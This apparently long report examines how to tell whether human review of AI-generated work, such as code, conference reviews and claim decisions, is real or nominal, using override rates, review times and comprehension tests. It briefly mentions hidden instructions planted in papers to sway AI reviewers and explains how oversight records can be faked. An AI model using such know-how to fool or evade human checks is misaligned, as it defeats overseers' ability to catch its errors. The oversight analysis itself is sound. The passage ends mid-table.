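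Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 4.5 points. To see whether this came from similar wording, Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews while keeping their content, which raised overlap by less than one point. Flagged reviews don't account for the whole increase, however, as overlap between unflagged ones also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. Some of their authors may have used AI without leaving traces, or the papers may have had more obvious faults. (Gusev discloses that AI models wrote all of the study's code and text.)

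The loss so far is small. Three reviews together raised 19.0 distinct problems in 2027, compared with 19.9 in 2026 and 19.7 in 2020. This is evidence against a general collapse in reviewing before 2027. But conferences assign several reviewers to get independent readings, and a fault that one model tends to miss will get past all the reviewers who rely on that model.

Discussion between reviewers won't necessarily restore that independence. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) examined how scores changed after authors replied at ICLR 2024 and 2025. The strongest predictors of score changes were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' ratings, so reviewers may partly be moving towards the group.

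### What organisers have changed

Conferences first tried disclosure. For 2026, ICLR required authors and reviewers to declare any use of a language model and held them responsible for what it produced. ICML went further and threatened to reject all submissions from people who abuse the review process. Its ban on AI had a modest but measurable effect, a 13-point difference in human-written reviews. The hidden instructions may not work again now that people know about them. One critic quoted by The Transmitter calls them a "poor mechanism" and says reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure.

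The newest rules limit the number of papers. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues describe a 2027 limit of 20 papers per author, or one for authors new to the field's main venues. ICLR rejects any excess at random. The lower limit is based on what happened in 2026 to papers with no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of them before review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. Such a limit saves reviewers' time without requiring them to read faster, but it also turns away some good work by newcomers. arXiv doesn't referee papers, but since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted survey articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere.

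AI can also help reviewers. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, which Kim and colleagues summarise, 27 percent of reviewers who received automated comments on their drafts revised their reviews. Judges who didn't know which version they were reading found the revised reviews more informative. Checking references is also cheap. Russinovich and colleagues report a cost of four cents per paper for one scan, and at that rate checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would cost less than $900.

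## What acceptance and override rates can and cannot show

Acceptance and override rates are the easiest evidence to collect about a reviewer, because most review systems already log them. The acceptance rate is the share of items the reviewer approves, and the override rate, *r*, is the share they reject, correct or send back. If both refer to the reviewer's first decision on each item, they add up to 100 percent. An override rate near zero could come from a reviewer who is rubber-stamping or from a careful reviewer who gets excellent work.

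### Two reviewers with the same record

The override rate adds the flawed items a reviewer catches to the sound ones they stop by mistake. In terms of the flaw rate *p*, the catch rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*, it is

*r* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The reviewer approves everything else, a share 1 − *r*, which includes the flawed items they missed. The flawed share of approved work is therefore

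*p* × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *r*)

An organisation can count *r* exactly, but one equation can't settle three unknowns. In the invented example below, two reviewers each handle 1,000 items.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items received | 10 | 50 |
| Flawed items returned | 8 | 10 |
| Sound items returned | 10 | 8 |
| Total overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Flawed items approved | 2 | 40 |
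| Flawed share of approved items | 0.2% | 4.1% |

A dashboard would show an override rate of 1.8 percent for both reviewers, yet about one in 491 of the careful reviewer's approvals is flawed, compared with one in 25 of the careless reviewer's. Checking whether the rejections were justified doesn't expose the careless reviewer either. The careless reviewer was right in 10 of 18 rejections and the careful reviewer in only 8, because a reviewer who receives a lot of flawed work can catch some of it with little effort.

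The log can also miss overrides. A developer may throw away three of an agent's attempts before opening a pull request, or a colleague may point out a bug in a chat message and get it fixed before the formal review. If a team does more of this, its recorded override rate will fall even though people are checking as much as before.

### When a low rate is conclusive

A low override rate is much more informative when the flaw rate has been measured separately. Suppose an independent second review of a random sample of submissions gives a flaw rate *p* of 5 percent, and the original reviewers override 1 percent. Out of 1,000 items, 50 are flawed and the reviewers stopped 10. Even if all 10 were flawed, at least 40 flawed items got through, so the reviewers caught at most 20 percent of the flaws.

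The general rule follows from the first formula. The false alarms, (1 − *p*) × *f*, can't be less than zero, so *p* × *h* can't be more than *r*, and

*h* ≤ *r* / *p*

This is a ceiling on the catch rate, and the true rate is usually lower. For the careless reviewer in the table, the ceiling is 36 percent and the true rate is 20 percent. The ceiling can show that a reviewer is missing flaws, but not that the reviewer is catching them. Once the override rate reaches the flaw rate, the ceiling is 100 percent or more and therefore uninformative, as it is for the careful reviewer.

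The estimate of *p* also needs care. If the second review found 10 flawed items in a sample of 200, the 95 percent confidence interval for the flaw rate runs from about 2.7 to 9 percent. At the low end, the ceiling on the share of flaws caught rises to about 37 percent, so the safe claim is that at least 63 percent get through. The second reviewers must also apply the same standard of "flawed" and sample the work as submitted.

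An organisation that can sample only approved work can still estimate the maximum share of flawed items its reviewers catch. If reviewers approve 990 of 1,000 items and a sample suggests that 4 percent of the approved items are flawed, they missed about 40 flawed items. They rejected only 10 items, so they caught at most 10 of about 50, or 20 percent.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) draws the extreme conclusion that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. This follows from the formula, since an override rate of zero forces the catch rate to zero. But the conclusion holds only over a long record, and a few dozen approvals without an override are weak evidence. If 1 percent of items are flawed, a perfect reviewer who never raises a false alarm has a 37 percent chance of meeting no flaw in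 100 items and a 5 percent chance in 300.

### Breaking the rate down

The first formula can be rearranged as

*r* = *f* + *p* × (*h* − *f*)

When the flaw rate rises by one percentage point, the override rate should rise by *h* − *f* points. If review is nominal, *h* and *f* are about equal, and the override rate hardly changes however bad the work gets. A known drop in the producer's quality is therefore especially useful for detecting nominal review. If a faulty update raised the flaw rate from 1 to 5 percent while *h* and *f* stayed as in the table, the careful reviewer's overrides would rise from 18 to about 50 per 1,000 items, and the careless reviewer's only from about 10 to 18.

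Real reviewers catch a larger share of flaws when flaws are common, so the jump in overrides after a faulty update may make their reviewing in ordinary weeks look better than it is. Reviewers who hear about the update may also send back more of everything, including sound work, which raises the override rate without any better judgement. A rise is more convincing evidence that they are catching flaws if it comes before anyone has told them about the update. Under the same formula, rising approvals of agents' code are hard to interpret because nobody measured the flaw rate alongside them.

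The reasons for overrides matter as much as their number. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are seriously flawed and reviewers return 60. The override rate is higher than the flaw rate, so it can't rule out that reviewers caught every flaw. But if the log shows that 55 of the returns were about naming and formatting and only 5 were about what the code does, reviewers recognised at most 5 of the 50 serious flaws, or 10 percent. A few of the other 55 changes may also have contained a serious flaw, but an author who is asked only to rename a variable will resubmit the change with the flaw still in it. The same calculation works for each level of severity. If ten changes contain a security hole and reviewers returned one change on security grounds, they noticed at most a tenth of the holes.

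A team's average can hide differences between individuals in the same way, since one conscientious person may account for nearly all the overrides. Comparing reviewers is fair only if they get similar work, but managers tend to send difficult changes to experienced people. Assigning some items at random gives reviewers the same flaw rate on average, so lasting differences in their override rates on those items must come from *h* or *f*.

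It also matters which of the AI's recommendations people override. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a lopsided pattern when it looked at automated recruitment tools. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores but focuses on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

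An overall override rate would hide the fact that a reviewer overrides the tool in only one direction. If the tool rates 20 of 100 candidates green and 50 red, and the manager turns down 8 of the green ones, the override rate is 8 percent, which looks healthy, but none of those overrides helped anyone rated red. An engineer who works with an AI code reviewer can be one-sided in the same way, disputing its warnings but never its all-clears. Worse, each dismissed warning may be logged as a human override, even though dismissing it let more code through.

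### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

An agreement in the log could mean that the reviewer reached the same view independently or that they went along with the AI. An organisation can distinguish the two by having the reviewer first examine the work without the AI's verdict and record a decision with a reason. The system then shows the AI's verdict, and the reviewer makes a final decision. This produces three entries per item instead of one.

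Ghanem proposes two indicators for such a system: the share of decisions with a judgement recorded in advance, and how often that judgement disagrees with the machine's. Some disagreement is normal even when both are good at the job. If the AI's verdict is wrong 5 percent of the time and the person's first judgement 10 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%

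of items. If the person makes every mistake the AI makes, plus some others, they will disagree on only 5 percent. So a rate well below 14 percent would suggest that the person shares the AI's blind spots, or saw its verdict first.

What reviewers do after disagreeing with the AI is at least as informative. Reviewers who drop nearly every objection when they learn that the AI approved the work add very little to its approval, even if their first judgement was independent. Some of these reversals will be correct, so someone has to check a sample of them.

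The record is fairly easy to fake. A reviewer can enter "approve" for every item without reading it. If the AI then objects to one item in ten, the log will show a 10 percent disagreement rate, which looks like real review even though every objection came from the AI. The entries worth counting are those where the person objected first and the AI did not.

AI-written code is itself the AI's answer, so reviewers have to see it, but the system can withhold the agent's rationale for why the code is right. Ghanem recommends this for code that handles logins, encryption or access rights, so that reviewers form their own view before reading the rationale. This protects them from a persuasive summary, but it also removes an explanation of intent, which reviewers of agent code already tend to lack. A statement of the requirement from whoever asked for the change would give them something to check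 the code against.

The evidence for this is thin so far. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people were less likely to rely uncritically on a machine's answer when they had to commit to their own before seeing it. Ghanem hypothesizes that reviewers' misses would then overlap less with the machine's errors, but the support for this is indirect.

### What regulators accept as evidence

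Data protection law mostly deals with decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, so it rarely applies to a pull request or a conference paper. But its regulators have spent longer than software teams working out how to tell whether a human decision was real.

The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* calls the analysis of why and how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output "a key part" of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO doesn't treat frequent agreement alone as proof of rubber-stamping, but it expects the organisation to have other evidence that the review was genuine.

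That guidance refers to an older version of the law. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK law has defined a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), a March 2026 consultation draft on automated decision-making, says that for every decision, the person involved must be able to change the outcome, understand the system and its limitations, and consider the relevant data. Occasional spot checks don't qualify because they leave some decisions unchecked. Organisations should record how the person was involved, but the draft doesn't specify what override rate would be sufficient. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

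In its audit advice, *Human review*, the ICO tells organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and have a way to re-review decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable. Such a re-review is possible only if the log identifies the reviewer.

The European Data Protection Board also reads Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation as requiring more than a perfunctory check, although Baum and Laux thought such a check could satisfy its bare wording. In guidelines quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Board says that an organisation can't avoid the rules by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The AI Act's oversight requirements, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises them, include staying alert to automation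 bias and being able to disregard, override or reverse an output. Being able to override an output is a much weaker condition than using that ability well, since a product can have an override function that nobody has ever used.

The Dutch authority comes closest to endorsing the override rate as a measure. According to its March 2025 consultation draft, quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, "a simple method" of monitoring is to count how often an assessor rejects the algorithm's outcome. The authority presents this count as a starting point for evaluation. It published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

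The Dutch Data Protection Authority asked the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, for a plan, by 1 December 2025, to test the automated tools that select taxpayers for scrutiny. In its response, the Belastingdienst listed the authority's concerns, including that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it. The administration therefore had to produce evidence of meaningful review, without the regulator first proving that officials were rubber-stamping. An organisation with no record of how its reviewers decide will struggle to answer such a concern, even if they decide well.

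### Why a target makes the rate worse

A high override rate can hide poor review. Reviewers may be correcting only style, for show, or they may distrust AI and send back sound work along with the flawed. Aiming for a higher rate, which is tempting when regulators and managers look at it, may therefore not improve review.

Setting a target for the override rate would mostly add to the appearance of review. Suppose management tells the two reviewers in the table to override at least 5 percent of items, so each must return 32 more. The careful reviewer has only two flawed items left to find, so at least 30 of the extra returns must be sound work. The careless reviewer can pick 32 approved items at random and complain about the comments. On average, that stops one or two more flaws and raises the catch rate from 20 to about 23 percent. But the careless reviewer's override rate now matches the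 flaw rate of 5 percent, so the ceiling calculation, the only one that could have exposed this reviewer, no longer works.

Most proposed remedies involve examining the decisions behind the acceptance or override rate. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, warns that frequent corrections aren't necessarily good oversight, and recommends examining reasons and review times together with individual cases. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, want reviewers to document why they agreed as well as why they disagreed, and someone to audit a sample of the agreements. The focus on agreements is right, because every flaw that escaped review is in work the reviewer accepted. However, written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be, now that a language model can supply a plausible one for any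 decision.

The ICO says reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, and that policies and training can't create this confidence without a supportive culture. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, similarly says that oversight depends on whether the institution will accept the consequences of an override. If every rejection delays a release and the reviewer gets the blame, a low override rate may reflect the management more than the reviewer's attention.

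There is also a way to make padding pointless, which is to have a second person judge a sample of the overrides. Call the share that stopped a flawed item *v*. The flawed items stopped are then *v* × *r* of the total, and dividing by the flaw rate gives the catch rate:

*h* = *v* × *r* / *p*

The estimate is 80 percent for the careful reviewer (8/18 × 1.8% / 1%) and 20 percent for the careless one (10/18 × 1.8% / 5%). A reviewer who returns sound items to pad the total raises *r* and lowers *v* by the same factor, so the estimate does not change.

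## Time per item, workload and the traces reviewers leave

An override rate is hard to interpret until someone has measured how much of the work is flawed. Reading time is easier to interpret in one respect, because reading takes some minimum time whether the work is good or bad. A team with 50 reviewer-hours a week can spend 30 minutes on each of 100 items. If coding agents raise the number of items to 800 and the team hires nobody, reviewers can spend at most 3 minutes and 45 seconds on each, on average.

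### What a minimum reading time can prove

Let *m* be the shortest time in which anyone could read an item well enough to judge it. Reviewers who spend *T* hours on *N* items can have read at most *T*/*m* of them, so the share they did not properly read is at least

1 − *T* / (*N* × *m*)

If a proper reading takes at least 10 minutes per item, the reviewers can have properly read at most 300 of the 800 items in 50 hours. They must have decided at least 500, or 62.5 percent, without a proper reading. The calculation needs only a timesheet and a count of decisions, so an implausibly high output, like that of a chemist discussed later, is a warning sign even where nobody timed individual items.

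The result depends on *m*, the minimum time assumed per item. At one minute per item, 800 items take just over 13 hours, and the calculation proves nothing. A team that wants an indisputable result should set *m* extremely low and accept that it will catch only the worst cases. The minimum also has to grow with the size of the item, since a 2,000-line feature takes longer to read than a one-line fix.

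A long review time doesn't prove that the review was real. A reviewer who logs thirty minutes on an item may have spent them reading closely, looking for style errors or taking a break. A time log can therefore prove only that some reviews were nominal.

Approvals a few seconds apart can wrongly suggest rubber-stamping, because a reviewer may read ten changes over a morning and then approve all ten within a minute. Comparing the total work approved that morning with the hours available to review it avoids that mistake.

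### Waiting, viewing and reading

| Quantity | What it covers | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | From submission to the reviewer's decision | Nearly every review system |
| Time on screen | While the item is open in front of the reviewer | Some specialised review software |
| Active reading | While the reviewer is paying attention to it | Almost nobody outside a laboratory |

GitHub's timestamps show only how long a change waited for review, which limits how long the reviewer could have spent reading it. A change approved after 40 seconds got at most 40 seconds of reading, unless the reviewer had seen an earlier draft. After a long wait, the reading time could have been short or long, so the growing delays before reviews of agent code don't show that reviewers read more closely, and those reviews came with fewer comments.

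### What happened when patent examiners had less time

The strongest evidence that less time causes more approvals comes from the US patent office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through promotions, each of which cut the hours they were allowed per application. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. The law presumes that an invention deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and write up a reason to refuse has to grant the patent.

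The data cover about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. Comparing each examiner with their own earlier record controls for lasting differences in strictness. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technology group, so the flaw rate *p* should stay the same when an examiner is promoted. If it does, any change in approvals must come from the examiner, which the studies of AI-written code could not establish.

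Patent examiners' grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points between grades GS-7 and GS-14, or by 10.3 points after Frakes and Wasserman controlled for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68 percent. Examiners at higher grades also made relatively fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

The extra patents seem to have been worse. Some owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval from both offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners, against an average of 44 percent. An unhurried examiner would have granted most of the GS-14 patents anyway, so the gap for the extra ones was probably much larger than 7 points.

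Promotion changes more than the time examiners are given. The last two promotions also free them from some of their supervisors' checks, but grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions, which formally brought no such freedom. Within a grade, grant rates jumped on promotion and eventually drifted down, which fits examiners learning to cope with a tighter schedule better than examiners growing lazy. Supervisors may still have relaxed their checks informally, as Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge, and the study measures the hours examiners were allowed, not the hours they spent reading.

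Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling all examiners' hours would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 percentage points. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) gives their later estimate as 19 points. Code review has a similar default, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong normally approves. But these examiners still had ten hours or more per application after losing half their time, so the study can't show what happens when review time falls from 30 minutes to four.

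### Reading speed and defects found

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, measured reading speed more directly. They used records from the Personal Software Process, in which developers log their time and defects while reviewing their own work. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in code. Speed still mattered after the analysis controlled for developer ability.

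AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an account from a vendor of review tools, recommends reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour and never more than 400 lines at once. Beyond those limits, reviewers found fewer defects per line. Part of that pattern would appear even if all reviewers were equally careful, because simple code is quicker to read and contains fewer defects.

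In 3 minutes and 45 seconds, a reviewer gets through 12 or 13 lines at 200 lines an hour, or about 31 at 500. These speeds help a team plan how many reviewers it needs, but they are too strict to serve as the minimum *m*, because someone who reads 1,000 lines an hour is still reading, though they will probably miss more.

### A legal speed limit for cervical smears

US law has for decades limited how fast people can screen cervical smears, or Pap tests. Screeners examine the smears under a microscope for the few abnormal cells that may precede cancer. In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* described cut-rate "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Abuses at the time included payment by the case and quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments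 in 1988.

Before the federal rules, California had a limit of 75 slides a day, but the law let technicians volunteer to read more. Many laboratories therefore got around the limit by paying per slide, the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reported. The federal rules closed that gap by setting an absolute maximum of 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. That works out to 12.5 slides an hour, the figure given in *Informatics applied to cytology*, or 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may read only 50. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires screeners to document their hours, so an inspector can calculate how many slides they read per hour.

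Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, says regulators chose the number "without any scientific backing". Later studies found that screeners miss more as their volume rises, which supports having a limit but not this particular one. New York is considering a stricter limit. The Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) would allow 80 gynecological slides a day, or six minutes each.

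Laboratories are also supposed to set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reconsider it every six months. Robert Bredt, an inspector, told Paxton that 95 to 99 percent of screeners are given the legal maximum. Bredt had never come across a laboratory that noticed its own violations, because staff checked the daily count without dividing it by the hours worked. More recently, a federal inspector's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) cited one laboratory for lacking procedures to record slides and hours or to reduce the limit for shorter shifts.

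Automation made it harder to count slides toward the daily cap. Some devices select the parts of a slide that look suspicious, and the Food and Drug Administration allowed screeners 200 slides a day with one device and 170 with another. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected parts and finds nothing, and as one and a half if the screener then examines the whole slide. The rule reflects the extra work, but where a laboratory treats the cap as a target, it discourages screeners from looking beyond the machine's selection. A software team could create the same incentive by giving reviewers credit for each change they clear with an AI summary.

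The law added two checks on accuracy. One is rescreening, in which a second person re-examines 10 percent of the slides a screener called negative. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains how to calculate a miss rate from random rescreening. Suppose a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and rescreening the other 980 finds five more. The laboratory missed 5 of 25, or 20 percent, so its catch rate *h* was 80 percent. Rescreening a tenth of the negatives would have found half a missed case on average, so a small laboratory needs a long time to get a usable estimate.

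Agreement rates can make such results look better than they are. A Rhode Island hospital rescreened almost 30,000 slides after inspectors found serious problems, and 99.4 percent of its original readings proved correct. If the other 0.6 percent were all missed abnormalities, and abnormal slides were as common as in the CDC example, the laboratory had missed about one in four abnormal slides.

The other check is a proficiency test for each screener. In 1997, the CDC said nobody had yet determined whether annual tests could identify weak screeners. A consortium of professional bodies later argued in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* that the programme had fundamental flaws, including its focus on individuals instead of laboratories. Moriarty thinks the tests mainly made people better at taking tests, and credits workload limits and rescreening with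 much of the improvement in screening since 1988.

That is an informed opinion. Nobody has isolated the effect of the speed limit, which came with rescreening and inspections that led regulators to sanction between 7.3 and 22.2 percent of laboratories a year. Laboratories also later changed how they prepared slides.

### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

At the American health insurer Cigna, the recorded times were so short that the choice of *m* hardly matters. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records of Cigna's PxDx system. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of those Cigna accepted for the procedure, and the company's doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

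The capacity calculation supports a similar conclusion without the 1.2-second figure. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two months of full-time work is roughly 330 hours, so even a doctor who did nothing else would have had about ten seconds per claim. Cigna's management already had this evidence, because it sent doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

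Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software that uses no artificial intelligence. Cigna says the software covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. It says nobody is refused care because the check takes place after treatment, and that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says its doctors review the mismatches, but Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

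Most of this reply defends the denials rather than the doctors' part in them. Matching codes may be a good way to decide a claim for a vitamin D test, but the software then makes the decision and the doctor's signature adds nothing. The time log is also not evidence that the denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80 percent of the denials customers appealed were overturned, but Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If both figures apply, appeals would reverse about 4 percent of all such denials and would not establish whether the rest were correct. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that Cigna has asked the courts to dismiss the resulting lawsuits.

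Patent examiners granted more patents when they were hurried, while Cigna's doctors denied claims. Both groups made the decision that took the least work, which in code review is usually approval.

### Whether comments reveal declining care

Code reviewers rarely leave a record of how long they spent reading, but many leave comments, and careless reviewers might write vaguer ones. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested this on the 400 repeat reviewers of agent code whose approvals had risen over time. They applied four standard measures to 10,104 comments and compared the first tenth of reviewers' histories with the last.

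| Measure | What it captures | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | How little the wording repeats itself | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Shannon entropy | How varied the words are, in bits per word | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | Code names, file paths and line numbers, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Constructive specificity | Share of comments with a suggestion, question or code block | 73.3% | 70.7% |

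None of these changes was statistically significant. Reviewers may have stayed just as careful, or the measures may be too crude to detect a difference. Entropy, for example, is −Σ *q* log₂ *q*, where *q* is each word's share of the comment. The median comment has 11 words, and if none repeats, its entropy is log₂ 11, or about 3.46, whatever its content. Restricting the analysis to comments of at least 15 words did not change the result.

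The researchers had more success with sentence embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings are close together. They averaged each reviewer's early comments and late comments separately. The distance between the two averages was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they randomly shuffled the same reviewer's comments. Reviewers' comments did change, but in different directions for different people, which is why averages across all reviewers stayed flat.

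This works poorly as an alarm. Yu, Liu and Zhang trained a small neural network to judge whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on early and late comments, was about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.74, but always answering "late" scores 0.71. Out of 100 groups of comments, 55 of them late, the network would correctly flag about 48 of the late ones and wrongly flag about 28 of the 45 early ones.

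The changes in language also came too late to serve as an early warning. Shifts in the approval rate predicted later shifts in technical specificity, while the reverse link was weak and disappeared after correction for multiple tests. A team would therefore notice a change sooner by tracking its approval rate than by analysing comments, but it couldn't tell from either whether the reviewers had become careless.

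Even a perfect detector of drift in reviewers' comments could not establish that they had stopped checking. The researchers had no record of which reviewers had stopped, so the network learned to recognise late comments rather than careless ones. Comments also change when reviewers move to another part of the project, learn an agent's habits, receive better code from it, or no longer need to explain a convention it now follows. Comparing the same reviewers' comments on human-written code would at least show whether the drift was specific to agent-written code.

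Reviewers can also easily produce comments without reading the change. They can ask a language model for three remarks and get varied wording, exact line numbers and a concrete suggestion, which would score well on all four measures. Starting to use a model could also show up as drift in the embeddings, even if the reviewer reads every line and only wants help with phrasing.

Time on screen is no harder to fake, and it is often inflated by accident. A reviewer who leaves eight changes open in separate tabs during an hour-long meeting is recorded as reading for eight hours. Comparing the total recorded time with the time that actually passed exposes that error, but it doesn't catch a reviewer who opens one change, waits ten minutes and approves it without reading it.

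## Testing whether the reviewer understood the work

A reviewer can spend ten minutes reading every line of a change and still be unable to say what it does with an unusual input. Asking questions about the change can reveal this when reading time can't. Like a time log, such a test is better at detecting superficial review than at confirming careful review. A reviewer who can't say how a change behaves couldn't have judged it properly, but one who can may still have approved it without thinking about the consequences.

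Many reviewers admit they only partly understand the AI-generated code they review. In the November 2026 LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 82 percent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. Another question found that 58 percent understand the intent but not every detail, and 11 percent mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. A code review vendor sponsored the survey and benefits if people doubt their own reading.

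Developers who submit a change may not understand it either. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49 percent said code authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26 percent said this happened less often.

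### Why confidence is a poor guide

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's overconfidence in their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

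*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers one explanation, which is that people confuse knowing what a device is for with knowing how its parts produce the result. An AI-written summary of a code change mostly describes what the change is for, so a reviewer who understands "the intent but not every detail" may feel better informed than they are. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause, that people count anything they could easily look up or get from an AI as something they already know.

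### Five questions about a seven-line change

Suppose a coding agent submits this change to a payment system:

```python
seen = set()
unique = []
for p in payments:
    key = (p.customer, p.amount)
    if key not in seen:
        seen.add(key)
        unique.append(p)
```

The agent's summary reads: "Removes duplicate payments, so we charge a customer only once if they submit the same request twice." The code keeps each payment in a batch unless an earlier one has the same customer and amount.

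Anyone who has read the summary can answer the question "What problem does this change prevent?" The questions below need more than that.

| What the reviewer must do | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new input | A customer places two separate $20 orders, and both payments are in the batch. How many does the code keep? | One |
| Explain why the author chose this approach | Why compare customers and amounts instead of payment numbers? | A resubmitted request gets a new number |
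| Name the assumption that carries the result | What must be true of customers for this to be safe? | Nobody makes two genuine payments of the same amount in one batch |
| Locate the source of a stated fault | Some customers never paid for their second order. Which line would cause that? | The line that sets `key` |
| Say what they did not check | What did you leave unchecked? | For example, whether both copies of a request always reach the same batch |

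A reviewer relying on the summary would probably answer "two" to the first question, because separate orders aren't duplicates. Whether the code's actual behavior is a defect depends on the business. A gym that bills each member once a month could safely use this code, but a shop would lose money. The question tests understanding whether or not the code is defective, so a team can ask it without waiting for a flawed change.

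Prediction questions are the easiest to mark, because the tester can run the code. The author has to supply the answer to the "why" question, and if the author doesn't have one, the team has learned that nobody knows the reason. The last question has no complete answer key, but a tester can compare the reply with what the reviewer opened or ran. Where possible, questions should cover more than a single line. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers can often settle questions about maintainability from nearby changed lines, but questions about functional defects require understanding the whole change.

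The tester should prepare the answers in advance and question the reviewer right after they record a decision. If reviewers can look at the code during the test without a time limit, someone who approved it without reading it can read it then. That is useful if the aim is to get the code read before it merges, but the test no longer measures how well the reviewer understood the code when approving it. A short time limit reduces the problem.

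### Scoring against people who saw only the summary

A raw score mixes what reviewers learned from the code with what they could have picked up from the summary or guessed. The team separates these by giving the same questions to comparable colleagues who have seen only the summary. A third group that studies the code closely before answering also helps, because even careful readers get some answers wrong. The scores below are invented.

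| Question | Summary only | Reviewers | Close readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What problem does the change prevent? | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| How many of the two $20 payments does the code keep? | 10% | 40% | 85% |

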